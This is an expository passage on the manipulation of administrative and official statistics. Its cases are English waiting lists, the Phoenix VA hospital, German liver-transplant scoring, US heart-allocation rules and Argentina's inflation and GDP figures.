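The Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed the waiting-list figures in March 2026. Its *Review of compliance with the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2026) concluded that they still met the official standards, but it made five recommendations, including more information on unreported removals and an analysis of why pathways close. The review described unreported removals as cases in which patients had completed their pathways, although whether they had is disputed.

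By July the regulator was more critical. Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote in a reply to Stuart Andrew that the statistics did not clearly distinguish treated patients from patients whom hospitals had removed without treatment, and did not show whether removed patients later returned to a list (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026). He credited NHS England for publishing its explanation of unreported removals and a national series counting them. On 6 November the regulator wrote to NHS England again about carrying out the recommendations (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2026).

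NHS England's *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics* announced a nine-week drive to improve the data in the summer and autumn of 2026, with a "deep dive" into the reasons for unreported removals. NHS England does not appear to have published the results by early December.

### Two proven cases

In December 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *Inappropriate Adjustments to NHS Waiting Lists* that nine English NHS trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had done so for about three years or more. One method was to suspend patients from the list under a rule meant for people who were temporarily unfit or unavailable, although these patients were neither. Junior staff made some of the changes by following an incorrect procedure, while other changes appeared to be deliberate.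 At five of the trusts, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders. Managers were under political pressure to shorten the lists, but they were not paid for each patient removed.

The American case was worse. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, had set a goal of seeing patients within 14 days of the date they wanted. Staff entered that date, so a clerk who found that the next free appointment was three months away could falsify the record by entering the appointment date as the one the patient had asked for. The computer would then show no wait.

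In 2014 the US Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general examined 226 patients at the department's hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. The official data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the inspectors found that the average was 115 days. They also found about 1,700 veterans waiting for care who were not on the official list. Waiting times had counted towards managers' bonuses and pay rises. In a nationwide audit that spring, 13 per cent of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had requested. The department's secretary resigned, and it dropped its 14-day waiting-time goal.

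### How to tell cleaning from manipulation

A high number of removals is weak evidence for or against manipulation, because a neglected list and a dishonest hospital both produce one. A surge just before the March target, which would normally be suspicious, is not much stronger evidence, because the government scheduled the third validation sprint for the preceding three months. It would be more informative to find that a hospital removed unusually many patients in their eighteenth week of waiting, just before they would have counted against it. Outdated records would hardly explain that pattern, since a duplicate is no more likely to turn up in week 18 than in week 16.

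The direction of the corrections would also help show whether a hospital had searched its records honestly. An honest search should find some patients who are missing from the list, such as those the booking system dropped after 180 days, as well as some who should not be on it. If a hospital reports thousands of removals and hardly any additions, either its errors happened to be almost all of one kind or it looked only for those it was paid to correct. Hospitals could favour removals without anyone intending to deceive, since they could receive £33 for a removal but nothing for an addition.

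Deleting a duplicate entry makes a waiting list more accurate, but removing a patient who still needs a knee operation because a text message went unanswered is selective counting, even if the clerk followed a written procedure. Moving the same patient to active monitoring for no medical reason would be reclassification. Many patients removed in these ways would presumably return to their doctor within months, so the share who come back with the same condition would be a good indicator of how often this happens. Hospital records hold that information, but the published statistics do not follow patients after they leave the list. It is also unclear whether the time a returning patient has already waited would count. In November 2025 the MP Caroline Johnson asked the health secretary whether someone who had waited a year and been through repeated validation would appear in the figures with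 the full year, and she got no direct answer.

The investigators in Phoenix found their proof in individual patients' records, and the same method would work in England at modest cost. Reviewers from outside the trusts could draw 1,000 of the paid clock stops at random, read the notes and telephone the patients. If 20 of those patients still needed the treatment they had been waiting for, that would suggest that hospitals had been paid for wrongly removing nearly 20,000 pathways over the year. It would not show that the wrongful removals were deliberate, but investigators could look for evidence of intent at the trusts where the errors clustered.

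## Organ waiting lists in Germany and the United States

In Germany, a formula largely decides which patient is offered a donor liver. It uses values that the patient's hospital reports, and nobody at the allocation office examines the patient. A hospital that reports a false value can move its patient ahead of sicker people elsewhere, some of whom will die waiting. In the United States, hospitals have been able since 2018 to move heart patients up the list by changing their treatment, without reporting anything false.

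### How the liver score works

In December 2006 Germany began ranking liver patients by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that predicts the risk of dying within three months. Patients with higher scores come first. The previous system had relied more on clinical judgement. Hospitals send the values used to calculate the score to Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands that allocates organs for eight countries. Some patients, such as those with liver cancer, can qualify for a substitute score because the formula understates their risk.

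The formula has three inputs. Bilirubin is a pigment that a failing liver does not clear from the blood, creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. With bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, the score is

MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 6.43

rounded to a whole number, with a maximum of 40. Any input below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0.

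Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have a deceptively low value. The formula therefore uses a creatinine of 4.0, whatever the blood test shows, if the patient has had dialysis at least twice in the past week or continuously for 24 hours (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021, *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease*).

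A hypothetical patient with a creatinine of 1.3, a bilirubin of 6.0 and an INR of 1.8 has a MELD score of 2.5 + 6.8 + 6.6 + 6.4, which rounds to 22. If the hospital falsely reports two sessions of dialysis, the creatinine term rises from 2.5 to 13.3 and the score becomes 33. According to *Experience Since MELD Implementation*, the mean score at which German patients received a liver through standard allocation was 34 in September 2010. The false report would therefore have put an offer within reach of a patient who otherwise had little prospect of one.

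A false report of dialysis adds 9.57 × ln(4/creatinine) points to a patient's score. A patient with healthy kidneys gains about 13 points and one whose creatinine is already 4.0 gains none, so the patients furthest from needing dialysis gain the most.

### The German scandal

In the summer of 2012, the public learned that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen were suspected of manipulating records to get their patients livers sooner. Zeier (2021) writes in *The Silence of Organizations* that prosecutors concentrated on 26 of the hospital's 91 cases from 2010 and 2011. Zeier, who heads the kidney department at Heidelberg's university hospital, recalls that rumours of manipulation had circulated at the German transplant society's annual meetings for a year or two.

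A commission of the German Medical Association, the hospital federation and the health insurers then examined all 24 liver programmes for 2010 and 2011. According to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by a German bioethics centre, the commission reported in September 2013 that it had found serious violations in Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and the Rechts der Isar hospital in Munich, with signs of "systematic and deliberate misstatements" to favour certain patients. Staff had reported dialysis that never took place, and Hunold and colleagues add that some had manipulated blood samples, which produces false values even if the laboratory tests them correctly.

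All 24 programmes used the same formula and faced the same shortage of livers, so those conditions alone cannot explain why four of them falsified data systematically. Zeier blames competition between centres for prestige, and surgical departments in which staff followed the chief rather than the guidelines. He says money was usually not a demonstrable motive, since the fees barely covered the cost of a transplant, although a larger programme could spread its fixed costs over more operations. He gives most weight to the shortage itself and to the strain of caring for patients close to death. Zeier is an insider and his explanation is sympathetic, but it resembles researchers' conclusion that New York's teachers raised marks mainly to spare pupils they knew.

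The problem predates the MELD formula. DW's *Organ scandal forces rethink of donor system* (2012) reported allegations that the surgeon at the centre of the Göttingen case had falsified data on more than 20 patients at his previous hospital, in Regensburg, between 2004 and 2006, almost entirely before Germany adopted MELD. Prosecutors looked into the Regensburg case at the time and decided that it amounted at most to an administrative offence. MELD may still have made falsification easier, because a doctor could calculate exactly what effect a false entry would have.

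Prosecutors charged the surgeon with eleven counts of attempted manslaughter and three of causing death through bodily harm, and asked for eight years in prison. On the attempted manslaughter counts, they argued that he had accepted the possible deaths of patients whom his own patients had overtaken on the waiting list. The court acquitted him of all charges in May 2015. DRZE reports that the judges disapproved of his conduct morally but held that it had not been punishable at the time. The Federal Court of Justice later confirmed the acquittal (Verrel, 2020, *Manipulation of medical patient data in organ transplantation as attempted homicide?*). Homicide law fits such cases badly because a false score moves many people down the list by one place each, and it is hard to prove which of them died for lack of that particular liver.

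### Organ donation after the scandal

In the first half of 2013, 459 people in Germany donated organs after their death, compared with 548 to 667 in the same months of earlier years. Ritschl, in *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*, found that the donation rate held steady at around 14 donors per million inhabitants from 2006 to 2011 and fell to 10.4 by 2015. Many people blamed the scandal for the decline.

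The scandal is unlikely to fully explain the decline in donations. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival and Waiting List Mortality in a Country with a Low Donation Rate* dates its start to 2010, two years before the scandal became public. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* reports that surveys found public consent to donation stable and high, and that the share of Germans with a donor card nearly doubled over the decade. The scandal probably contributed to the sudden drop in 2013, but the evidence that it kept donations low for years afterwards is much weaker.

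### Controls since 2012, and what they found

Since 2012 the commission has been able to inspect any transplant centre without a concrete suspicion. Zeier describes another change that may matter as much. Treating doctors can no longer enter data in Eurotransplant's database themselves, and in most centres transplant coordinators now do it.

During the scandal, some people called for a rule requiring two doctors to sign off each report. Günter Kirste, then medical director of the foundation that organises organ donation in Germany, told DW that this would not help much, because two people had apparently been involved in Göttingen. He wanted approval from a specialist with no connection to transplant medicine. The head of a large heart transplant centre said in the same DW report that at least five doctors would have to collude to falsify a case at his clinic, and that liver cases were probably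 easier to manipulate because so few laboratory values counted. But Zeier notes that later audits also found deviations in heart and lung programmes.

In November 2012, Leipzig, one of the four hospitals with systematic violations, put its laboratory in charge of checking scores. Doctors have to order all three blood tests together and state whether the patient is on dialysis or blood thinners. The laboratory compares the results with the patient's earlier values and with other signs of liver function, and the transplant office checks the dialysis records.

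Hunold and colleagues reviewed the first six years, in which the laboratory handled 7,270 requests for a score. It initially stopped 193 (2.7 per cent), and 145 never became valid. In 30 cases a doctor had wrongly reported dialysis, and correcting the entry lowered the median score from 33.0 to 22.5. In four cases a doctor had not reported dialysis that had taken place. Blood thinners, which raise the INR, had distorted another 24 scores.

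According to the study, none of the errors was deliberate. In eight of the 30 cases the patient had received dialysis, but not enough to count, and most of the others were apparently mistakes in filling in the order. However, the laboratory learned this largely by asking the doctors who had placed the orders, so the finding is reassuring but not conclusive. An innocent error of this kind benefits the patient as much as a fraudulent one, and the check stops both. But the laboratory cannot use the test results to rule out blood thinners that have changed the INR only slightly.

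Comparing records would also fail to catch a doctor who really put a patient on dialysis twice in one week without a medical reason, because the report would be true. The score would still rise to 33. No inquiry into the German liver programmes is known to have found a case of this, but the American heart rules gave doctors a similar opportunity.

### Priority by treatment in the United States

On 18 October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, replaced its three urgency levels for adult heart patients with six. The old top level had become too broad. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) cites waiting-list mortality within that level ranging from 4.8 per cent for patients with an infected implanted pump to 35.7 per cent for those on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the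 body.

The OPTN considered a heart score like MELD, but dropped the idea because the score would take a long time to develop and would have to keep up with rapidly changing devices. Instead, it used treatment as the main sign of urgency. Patients on ECMO can get status 1. Those with a balloon pump, which inflates and deflates a balloon in the main artery to help the heart, can get status 2. Patients who are monitored while on high doses of heart-strengthening drugs get status 3. A stable patient living at home with a surgically implanted pump normally gets status 4. The hospital submits a form to justify the status, and for some treatments it must also report measurements such as blood pressure.

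Two doctors could therefore defensibly treat the same failing heart differently and put the patient in different places on the list. People warned of this before the rules took effect. In *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for the OPTN's board, Carmack (2023) recounts that commentators said in 2016 that hospitals would insert balloon pumps to gain priority, since the pumps are relatively easy to insert. The committee tightened the criteria but kept the pumps in status 2, because patients who had them were then dying at rates similar to those of others in that group. In June 2018 the OPTN's ethics committee wrote that a doctor could raise a patient's priority with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity".

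### How much practice changed

*Age Is a Predictor of In-Hospital Outcomes for Left Ventricular Assist Device Implantation* (Akkawi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of candidates with a balloon pump rose from 7.48 to 27.0 per cent, and the share on ECMO from 1.02 to 5.28 per cent. These figures come from earlier research, and "candidates" seems to be the wrong word. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same change in ECMO among patients who received a heart. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports balloon pump use in the most urgent groups, excluding anyone on ECMO.

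| Source | Patients counted | Treatment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkawi and colleagues | Described as candidates | Balloon pump | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| Carmack | At transplant | Balloon pump | 13% | Nearly 40% |
| White and colleagues | High urgency, at listing | Balloon pump | 15% | 33% |
| White and colleagues | High urgency, at transplant | Balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| Akkawi and colleagues | Described as candidates | ECMO | 1.0% | 5.3% |
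| Kim and colleagues | At transplant | ECMO | 1.2% | 6.1% |

Giving priority to patients with balloon pumps would have raised their share of transplant recipients even if no doctor had changed a treatment. Suppose 100 people are waiting for a heart, 10 of them have balloon pumps, and 30 hearts become available. If the pumps bring no priority, about three of the 30 recipients will have one. If patients with pumps go first, all 10 get a heart and make up a third of the recipients.

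The figures at listing are better evidence of changed treatment, and they rose less. *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy on the Treatment of United States Adult Heart Transplant Candidates* compared about 1,600 patients listed before the change with a similar number listed after it. Listings justified by a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points and those justified by ECMO by 1.2 points, while listings with low doses of heart drugs fell by 18 points. The researchers also estimated what share of the earlier patients would have qualified for each of the six new levels. The share in status 2 after the change was 14 points higher than this estimate.

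### Sicker patients, better technology or a better rank

White and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have become more willing to list very sick patients because they knew a heart would now come quickly. They also think wider use of new technology could have kept more such patients alive and eligible. Either explanation would make the rise in devices good news. Among the patients they studied, the share who died or deteriorated on the waiting list within a year fell from 19 to 7 per cent, and survival three years after transplant hardly changed.

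Messick (2025), in *Escalation of Status for Time on Left Ventricular Assist Device*, cites a study by Varshney and colleagues of patients whose worsening heart failure had led to shock. In the year after the new rules, temporary devices became more common for these patients in transplant centres but not in other cardiac intensive care units. Better technology does not explain this difference, since it should have reached both. Transplant centres alone may have received an influx of sicker patients, but the most straightforward explanation is that the centres with something to gain from the rules changed their treatment.

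Another sign comes from patients with stiff or thickened hearts or congenital heart disease, whom such devices do not generally help. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic, or congenital cardiomyopathies* found that most of them joined the list in status 4 and tended to be in status 2 by the time of their transplant, apparently because of balloon pumps.

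By 2022, patients with balloon pumps were dying on the waiting list at rates closer to those of status 3 patients than to those of other status 2 patients. This would be expected if hospitals had begun giving pumps to less urgent patients. That would be a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the pump would have become a less reliable sign of urgency once it brought priority. But faster transplants and better care could also have lowered the death rate.

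The case is weaker for ECMO, a far more drastic treatment. According to their records, patients who received it after the change were about as sick as those who received it before, with about 31 per cent on a ventilator compared with 30 per cent earlier. Their one-year survival after transplant rose from 69 to 84 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to shorter waits, though they accept that doctors may have started to choose healthier patients. The earlier group had only 50 people.

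The evidence suggests that sicker patients received priority as intended and that doctors also changed how they used balloon pumps, but it does not show how many of the pumps were unnecessary. A doctor who avoids unnecessary pumps puts their patient behind those of less scrupulous colleagues. Patients with stable implanted pumps lost out. Messick cites research in which, among patients given an implanted pump as a bridge to transplant, the share who received a transplant fell from 35 to 18.6 per cent. The improvement that White and colleagues report does not measure how these patients fared, since most were no longer in the high-urgency group.

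If a doctor gave a patient a balloon pump to move them up the waiting list, an auditor would find nothing wrong in the records. The patient does have the pump, the measurements are genuine and the form is accurate. Only another doctor could question the decision, by arguing that drugs would have been enough, and the treating doctor could reasonably disagree.

### What the rule-makers did next

Hospitals can also request an exception for a patient who does not meet the criteria for a status but seems as much at risk as patients who do. *Status 2 upgrade indication impacts posttransplant mortality in patients bridged with intraaortic balloon pump* (2024) reports that 38 per cent of the 1,284 patients who received a heart while on a balloon pump between November 2018 and December 2020 had been listed by exception. Regional boards of transplant professionals review the requests. Each board used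 to judge requests from its own region, but since October 2018 it has judged those from other regions (Martinez and Lindblad, *Five-Year Monitoring of Heart Allocation Proposal to Modify the Heart Allocation System*, 2024). This removes some of the temptation to favour neighbouring hospitals. But the boards review requests only after the hospital has assigned the status, and half of status 2 patients in one study received a heart within six days.

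The OPTN's heart committee considered moving patients on balloon pumps to status 3, but decided against it because the pump is the best treatment for some very urgent patients. Instead, it proposed that hospitals first show that heart drugs have failed, and then show every 14 days that the patient still cannot manage without the pump. Emergencies are exempt. The committee applied the same test to other devices that doctors insert through a blood vessel, so that hospitals would not switch to those. It left out devices that require major surgery because it thought them too invasive for anyone to use just to raise a patient's rank.

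Carmack reports that between 65 and 83 per cent of the balloon-pump listings from the first three years would have failed the new test. The share that was unjustified may be lower, because hospitals did not have to record failed drug treatment at the time, and some may have tried it without noting it on the form.

The board approved the change in December 2023, but at the end of April 2025 the change was still waiting for clearance from the White House budget office and had not taken effect. The new test still depends partly on treatment, so a hospital that wanted status 2 for a patient could give the drugs first.

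In June 2025 the committee proposed a different kind of criterion, based on how long a patient has lived with an implanted pump. Patients would move up to status 3 after six years and to status 2 after eight. In a second phase, these periods would fall to five and seven years. A hospital can choose whether to implant a pump, but it cannot shorten the required time, and the date of the operation is easy to check.

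## National accounts and official prices

After 2005, Argentina's government owed money under two kinds of security, one tied to the country's inflation rate and the other to its economic growth. INDEC, the national statistics office under the economy ministry, calculated both figures. The government therefore published the numbers that determined how much it owed, whereas a German hospital that invented a dialysis session was deceiving an allocation office in another country.

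### How contracts use prices and output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is an estimate of the value of everything a country produces in a year. To see whether output has grown, statisticians can value each year's production at the prices of one fixed base year, so that rising prices alone do not look like growth. The result is known as real GDP. The consumer price index (CPI) tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases:

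CPI = 100 × Σ *w*ᵢ (*p*ᵢ now / *p*ᵢ in the base period)

where *p*ᵢ is the price of item *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of household spending that went on it in the base period. Inflation is the percentage rise in this index.

Neither GDP nor official price figures are administrative statistics in the strict sense, because statistics offices send out collectors to record prices and build GDP from a mixture of surveys, official records and estimates. GDP also leaves more room for judgement than a count of burglaries. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), part of the London case described below, the Court of Appeal observed that a country can to a significant extent choose how it estimates GDP, including whether to count the black economy.

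A contract can nevertheless treat such an estimate as fact. The borrower on an inflation-indexed bond raises the debt in line with the published index, and the lenders have no say in the result. Argentina's growth-linked securities defined GDP as the figure "published by INDEC". The economy ministry calculated the payment, and its calculation bound investors unless the ministry had acted in bad faith, committed wilful misconduct or made an obvious error.

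### The intervention of 2007

In early 2007 the Argentine government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index with its own appointee. An INDEC employee named Llaneza recalled in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina's INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* that the government had disliked the figure for that January. The government had already tried to find out which shops INDEC's collectors visited, according to the slides of Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021). Someone with that list could pressure those shops to hold their prices down, and the collectors would then record true prices that were no longer typical.

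Argentina's official inflation soon looked implausibly low to shoppers, and *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) provided stronger evidence by comparing it with an independent benchmark. Alberto Cavallo, an economist, built indexes from prices on the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries from October 2007 to March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his indexes were close to official inflation in both level and main movements. In Argentina, the online index rose by an average of 20.1 per cent a year, while the official one rose by 8.5 per cent.

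(Cavallo also describes Argentina's online inflation as "nearly three times" the official estimate, although 20.1 is only about 2.4 times 8.5. The phrase fits the cumulative rise better. Over the whole period, those annual rates add up to about 87 per cent against 32.)

Supermarkets do not sell housing, bus rides or haircuts, so the online index covers only part of what households buy. If supermarket goods made up 40 per cent of the official basket and rose by 20.1 per cent a year while the whole basket rose by 8.5 per cent, everything else must have risen by less than 1 per cent a year. Argentina did hold down energy prices and transport fares with subsidies, which accounts for some of the gap, but rents, school fees and restaurant prices are unlikely to have stood still as well. The results from the other four countries show that prices from one supermarket's website can track official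 inflation when nobody is interfering with the official figures. Cavallo's comparison can't show who altered the Argentine index or at what stage.

### What a lower inflation rate saves

An investor holds an inflation-indexed bond with a face value of 1,000 pesos that falls due in three years. The government has to repay 1,732 pesos (1,000 × 1.201³) if official inflation is 20.1 per cent a year, but only 1,277 if it is 8.5 per cent. The lower rate saves the government 455 pesos, just over a quarter of what it would otherwise owe. If prices actually rise 20.1 per cent a year, the investor's 1,277 pesos buy only what 737 pesos bought at the start. The government also pays less interest, because interest is calculated on the adjusted principal. A 2 per cent coupon in the third year comes to 25.5 pesos instead of 34.6.

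These numbers probably overstate the saving somewhat, because they use the supermarket index as the true inflation rate for all prices. But even small distortions have a large effect. If a government has 100 billion pesos of such bonds outstanding, each percentage point it leaves out of a year's inflation cuts its debt by a billion pesos.

The saving gave the government a motive but does not show that the government acted on it. Argentina held a presidential election in October 2007, and a government facing voters would want low inflation figures even if it had never issued an indexed bond.

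### The same distortion raises growth

Low inflation figures could also cost the government money. To calculate an industry's real growth, statisticians often take the value of its output in current pesos and remove the effect of rising prices. If output rises by 25 per cent in current pesos and prices rise by 20 per cent, real growth is 1.25 / 1.20 − 1, or 4.2 per cent. If the statisticians use a price index that has risen by only 18 per cent, they get 5.9 per cent. For other industries they count physical quantities instead, so a false price index distorts only part of GDP.

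Higher growth was expensive because of the securities that Argentina had issued when it restructured its defaulted debt in 2005 and again in 2010. Creditors gave up about three-quarters of what they were owed. Some of them thought the government's forecast of 3 per cent long-term growth was too pessimistic, so it offered them a share of the gains if the economy did better. The contract contained a table of expected real GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034. Holders received a payment for a given year only if

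- real GDP was above the level in the table,
- real GDP had grown faster than the table did that year, and
- total payments stayed within 48 per cent of the securities' face value.

If all of this held, the holders shared 5 per cent of the amount by which GDP exceeded the table, measured in current prices. Whether they were paid therefore depended on the growth rate, and how much they were paid depended on how far GDP had already risen above the table. For 2013, the table implied growth of 3.22 per cent. Investors would receive more than a billion euros if growth was slightly higher than that and nothing if it was slightly lower. The threshold was as sharp as Colombia's poverty score of 47, but a single agency reported the figure and far more money was at stake.

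Argentina's experience in 2008 suggests how costly overstated growth could be. INDEC's original series showed growth of 6.76 per cent that year, and Argentina paid for 2008 on that figure. A later series with a newer base year put growth at 3.10 per cent, below the 3.30 per cent implied by the table. The High Court of Justice's *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023) records that Argentina had paid about 10 billion dollars on its growth-linked securities by the time of the London trial. The gap between the two series does not prove falsification, because they measure different things in different ways, but if anyone did inflate GDP in those years, they did not do it to save money on these securities.

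### The IMF's censure and the new base year

From June 2011 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) pressed Argentina to correct its price index and GDP figures. On 1 February 2013 it issued a declaration of censure against Argentina for inaccurate reporting, its first against any member. Argentina could have lost the right to borrow from the IMF if it still failed to correct the data. On GDP, the IMF mainly objected that the method was outdated and therefore overstated output, and it cited much lower estimates by private analysts. It wanted the national statistics agency, INDEC, to replace the 1993 base year with 2004.

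INDEC missed several deadlines and then published its first GDP figures in 2004 prices on 27 March 2014. According to the version it published that September, the economy had grown by 2.93 per cent in 2013, less than the 3.22 per cent in the table. In December the ministry announced that it would pay nothing for that year.

Some of this looks suspicious. The ministry had set aside money for the payment in its 2014 budget, using forecasts in 1993 prices. INDEC also had fourth-quarter figures for 2013 in the old prices but didn't publish them, so investors could not see what growth would have been under the old method. Investors later sued and accused Argentina of producing the March 2014 data in bad faith.

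There is also an innocent account, and it is a strong one. The IMF had asked for exactly this change, to exactly this base year, nearly three years earlier, and had set the end of March 2014 as the date for the first figures. International guidelines recommend a new base year every five to ten years, and Argentina's was two decades old. Statistics offices normally drop the old series when they introduce a new one. In 2016, under a different government, the estimate of growth for 2013 fell again, to 2.3 per cent. (That government had inherited the debt, so it was not a disinterested witness either.)

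Of the four categories, a new base year is closest to selective counting, because it changes what the figure includes. The difference is that statisticians are supposed to change the base year from time to time, so someone who wanted to exploit the change would only have to choose the right year.

### What the London courts decided

Four investment firms, led by Palladian Partners, sued in London over the securities denominated in euros. The case turned on one sentence in the contract, which said how to adjust the table when INDEC changed the base year. The adjustment multiplies the table's figure for a year by

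GDP for such year in new prices / GDP for such year in 1993 prices

Argentina argued that it had to calculate the ratio only once, for 2012, and apply it to all later years. Multiplying the whole table by a constant does not change its growth rates, so the hurdle for 2013 stayed at 3.22 per cent and growth of 2.93 per cent fell short. The investors argued that the sentence required a new ratio every year.

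The difference becomes clear if *N* stands for GDP in new prices, *O* for GDP in old prices and *B* for the figure in the table. With a new ratio each year, the growth condition for 2013 is

*N*₂₀₁₃ / *N*₂₀₁₂ > (*B*₂₀₁₃ / *B*₂₀₁₂) × (*N*₂₀₁₃ / *N*₂₀₁₂) × (*O*₂₀₁₂ / *O*₂₀₁₃)

The new-price terms cancel, leaving *O*₂₀₁₃ / *O*₂₀₁₂ > *B*₂₀₁₃ / *B*₂₀₁₂. Growth must still exceed 3.22 per cent, measured in 1993 prices, however often INDEC changes its base year. Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the 2005 restructuring as finance secretary, wrote in 2014 that the adjusted threshold was about 1.38 per cent and that the securities should pay. His figure implies growth of nearly 5 per cent in 1993 prices.

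On 5 April 2023 the High Court ruled for the investors. It held that Argentina owed about €1.33 billion for 2013 on all the euro securities, plus interest from December 2014. The four firms' share was €643 million. The court also ordered Argentina to apply the annual adjustment in future, which requires it to keep producing GDP figures in 1993 prices. Experts on both sides agreed that no statistics office had ever kept producing figures in the old prices after changing its base year.

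The court did not decide whether Argentina had manipulated its GDP. Mr Justice Picken wrote that he did not need to consider bad faith, since the investors had won on the wording, and that it would be undesirable to do so when the allegation was so serious and concerned a sovereign state. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal on 12 June 2024 and confirmed that the question of bad faith remained undecided. In October 2024 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear the case, which gave Argentina 45 days to pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024).

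The ruling reduced the advantage of choosing a convenient base year. The investors had argued that Argentina's reading of the contract would put the outcome "within the Republic's gift" and so invite manipulation. But this was one of several commercial arguments, and the courts decided the case mainly on the contract's wording.

At the end of June 2026, Argentina still had to settle the London judgment, as well as new claims, according to *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (Maza, 2026). The following month, the analyst Sebastián Maril said that the case was no longer a legal problem but a debt that the government had to finance (Noticias y Protagonistas, 2026, *Sebastián Maril*).

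### The price index in 2025 and 2026

The IMF lifted its censure of Argentina in November 2016, after a new government had overhauled the statistics. The current dispute concerns the price index's old basket of goods, which still uses spending weights from 2004. With the IMF's help, the statistics agency, INDEC, had prepared a new index with weights from a 2017–18 household survey. It was due in mid-2025 but was delayed until the January 2026 figures, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026).

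INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned on 2 February, eight days before those figures were due, and its technical director, Pedro Lines, replaced him. The economy minister, Luis Caputo, announced that the new index would have to wait "until the disinflation process is consolidated", and gave no date. He said the change would make "virtually no difference", MercoPress (2026) reported.

The new weights are higher for services such as utilities and rent, and lower for food. In a simplified example, if services rise by 3.5 per cent in a month and goods by 1.5 per cent, a basket with 30 per cent services shows inflation of 2.1 per cent, and one with 40 per cent services shows 2.3 per cent. When services rise more slowly than goods, the newer basket gives the lower figure. The weights also affect people who own no bonds, because since 2024 Argentina has raised pensions every month in line with the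 index.

The American Statistical Association described the delay as interference in its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) and said the new method had been ready for over a year. Caputo said there was "nothing to hide", according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief's departure* (2026). But he acknowledged that Lavagna had left because he disagreed with the delay, as Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) reports.

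Nobody has shown that INDEC is recording false prices, so on present evidence Llaneza went too far in telling the Buenos Aires Herald that the episode felt like 2007 again. But Caputo's reason for the delay is still troubling. If a government will adopt a better method only once inflation has fallen, its choice of method depends on the result that method is likely to give. If the change makes virtually no difference, it is hard to see why it had to wait.

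The figures published since then are inconclusive. For July 2026 INDEC reported monthly inflation of 2.1 per cent while the city of Buenos Aires measured 2.9 per cent, and Perfil's *Inflación* (2026) describes the renewed argument over official measurement. A city and a country can have different inflation rates, and the two indexes use different weights, so one month's gap is weak evidence of manipulation. INDEC's figure for October was 2.2 per cent, above the 1.9 per cent that forecasters had expected (Lopez, *Argentina October Inflation Rises to 2.2%*, 2026). An office lowering its figures to please the minister would presumably have reported a smaller number. Annual inflation was 33.1 per cent, slightly higher than the 31.5 per cent for 2025, so the minister's condition for introducing the new index seemed no closer to being met.

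### Night-time lights in autocracies and democracies

One country's history can't show how common such distortion is. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with the night-time light recorded by satellites. This light increases as an economy grows because people light more homes, roads and factories. A statistics office can't edit the satellite measurements.

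Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, did not need lights to measure GDP accurately. He needed only the relationship between the two. In simplified form, he estimated

ln(reported GDP) = (β + λ*A*) × ln(lights) + other terms

where *A* is zero for the most democratic countries and rises as a country becomes more authoritarian. In a full democracy, 1 per cent more light goes with β per cent more GDP. If governments everywhere reported equally honestly, and lights reflected growth in the same way everywhere, λ would be zero. Martínez found that it was positive, which means that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in an autocracy.

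Suppose night-time lights increase by 10 per cent in a democracy and an autocracy, and the democracy reports growth of 3 per cent while the autocracy reports 4.05 per cent. If the democracy's figure is right and lights work in the same way in both places, the autocracy has overstated its growth by 35 per cent, which is Martínez's actual estimate for autocracies. This means 35 per cent of the growth rate, not 35 percentage points, so a government whose economy grew by 4 per cent would report 5.4 per cent. After 20 years at these rates, an economy that had slightly more than doubled would appear to have almost tripled.

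Autocracies might report more growth for each unit of light without any dishonesty if they grow more through activities that give off little light. Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an early version of the study, tested several explanations of this kind, including economic structure, electrification, urbanisation and the competence of statistics offices. None of them explained the difference, though characteristics that nobody has measured might.

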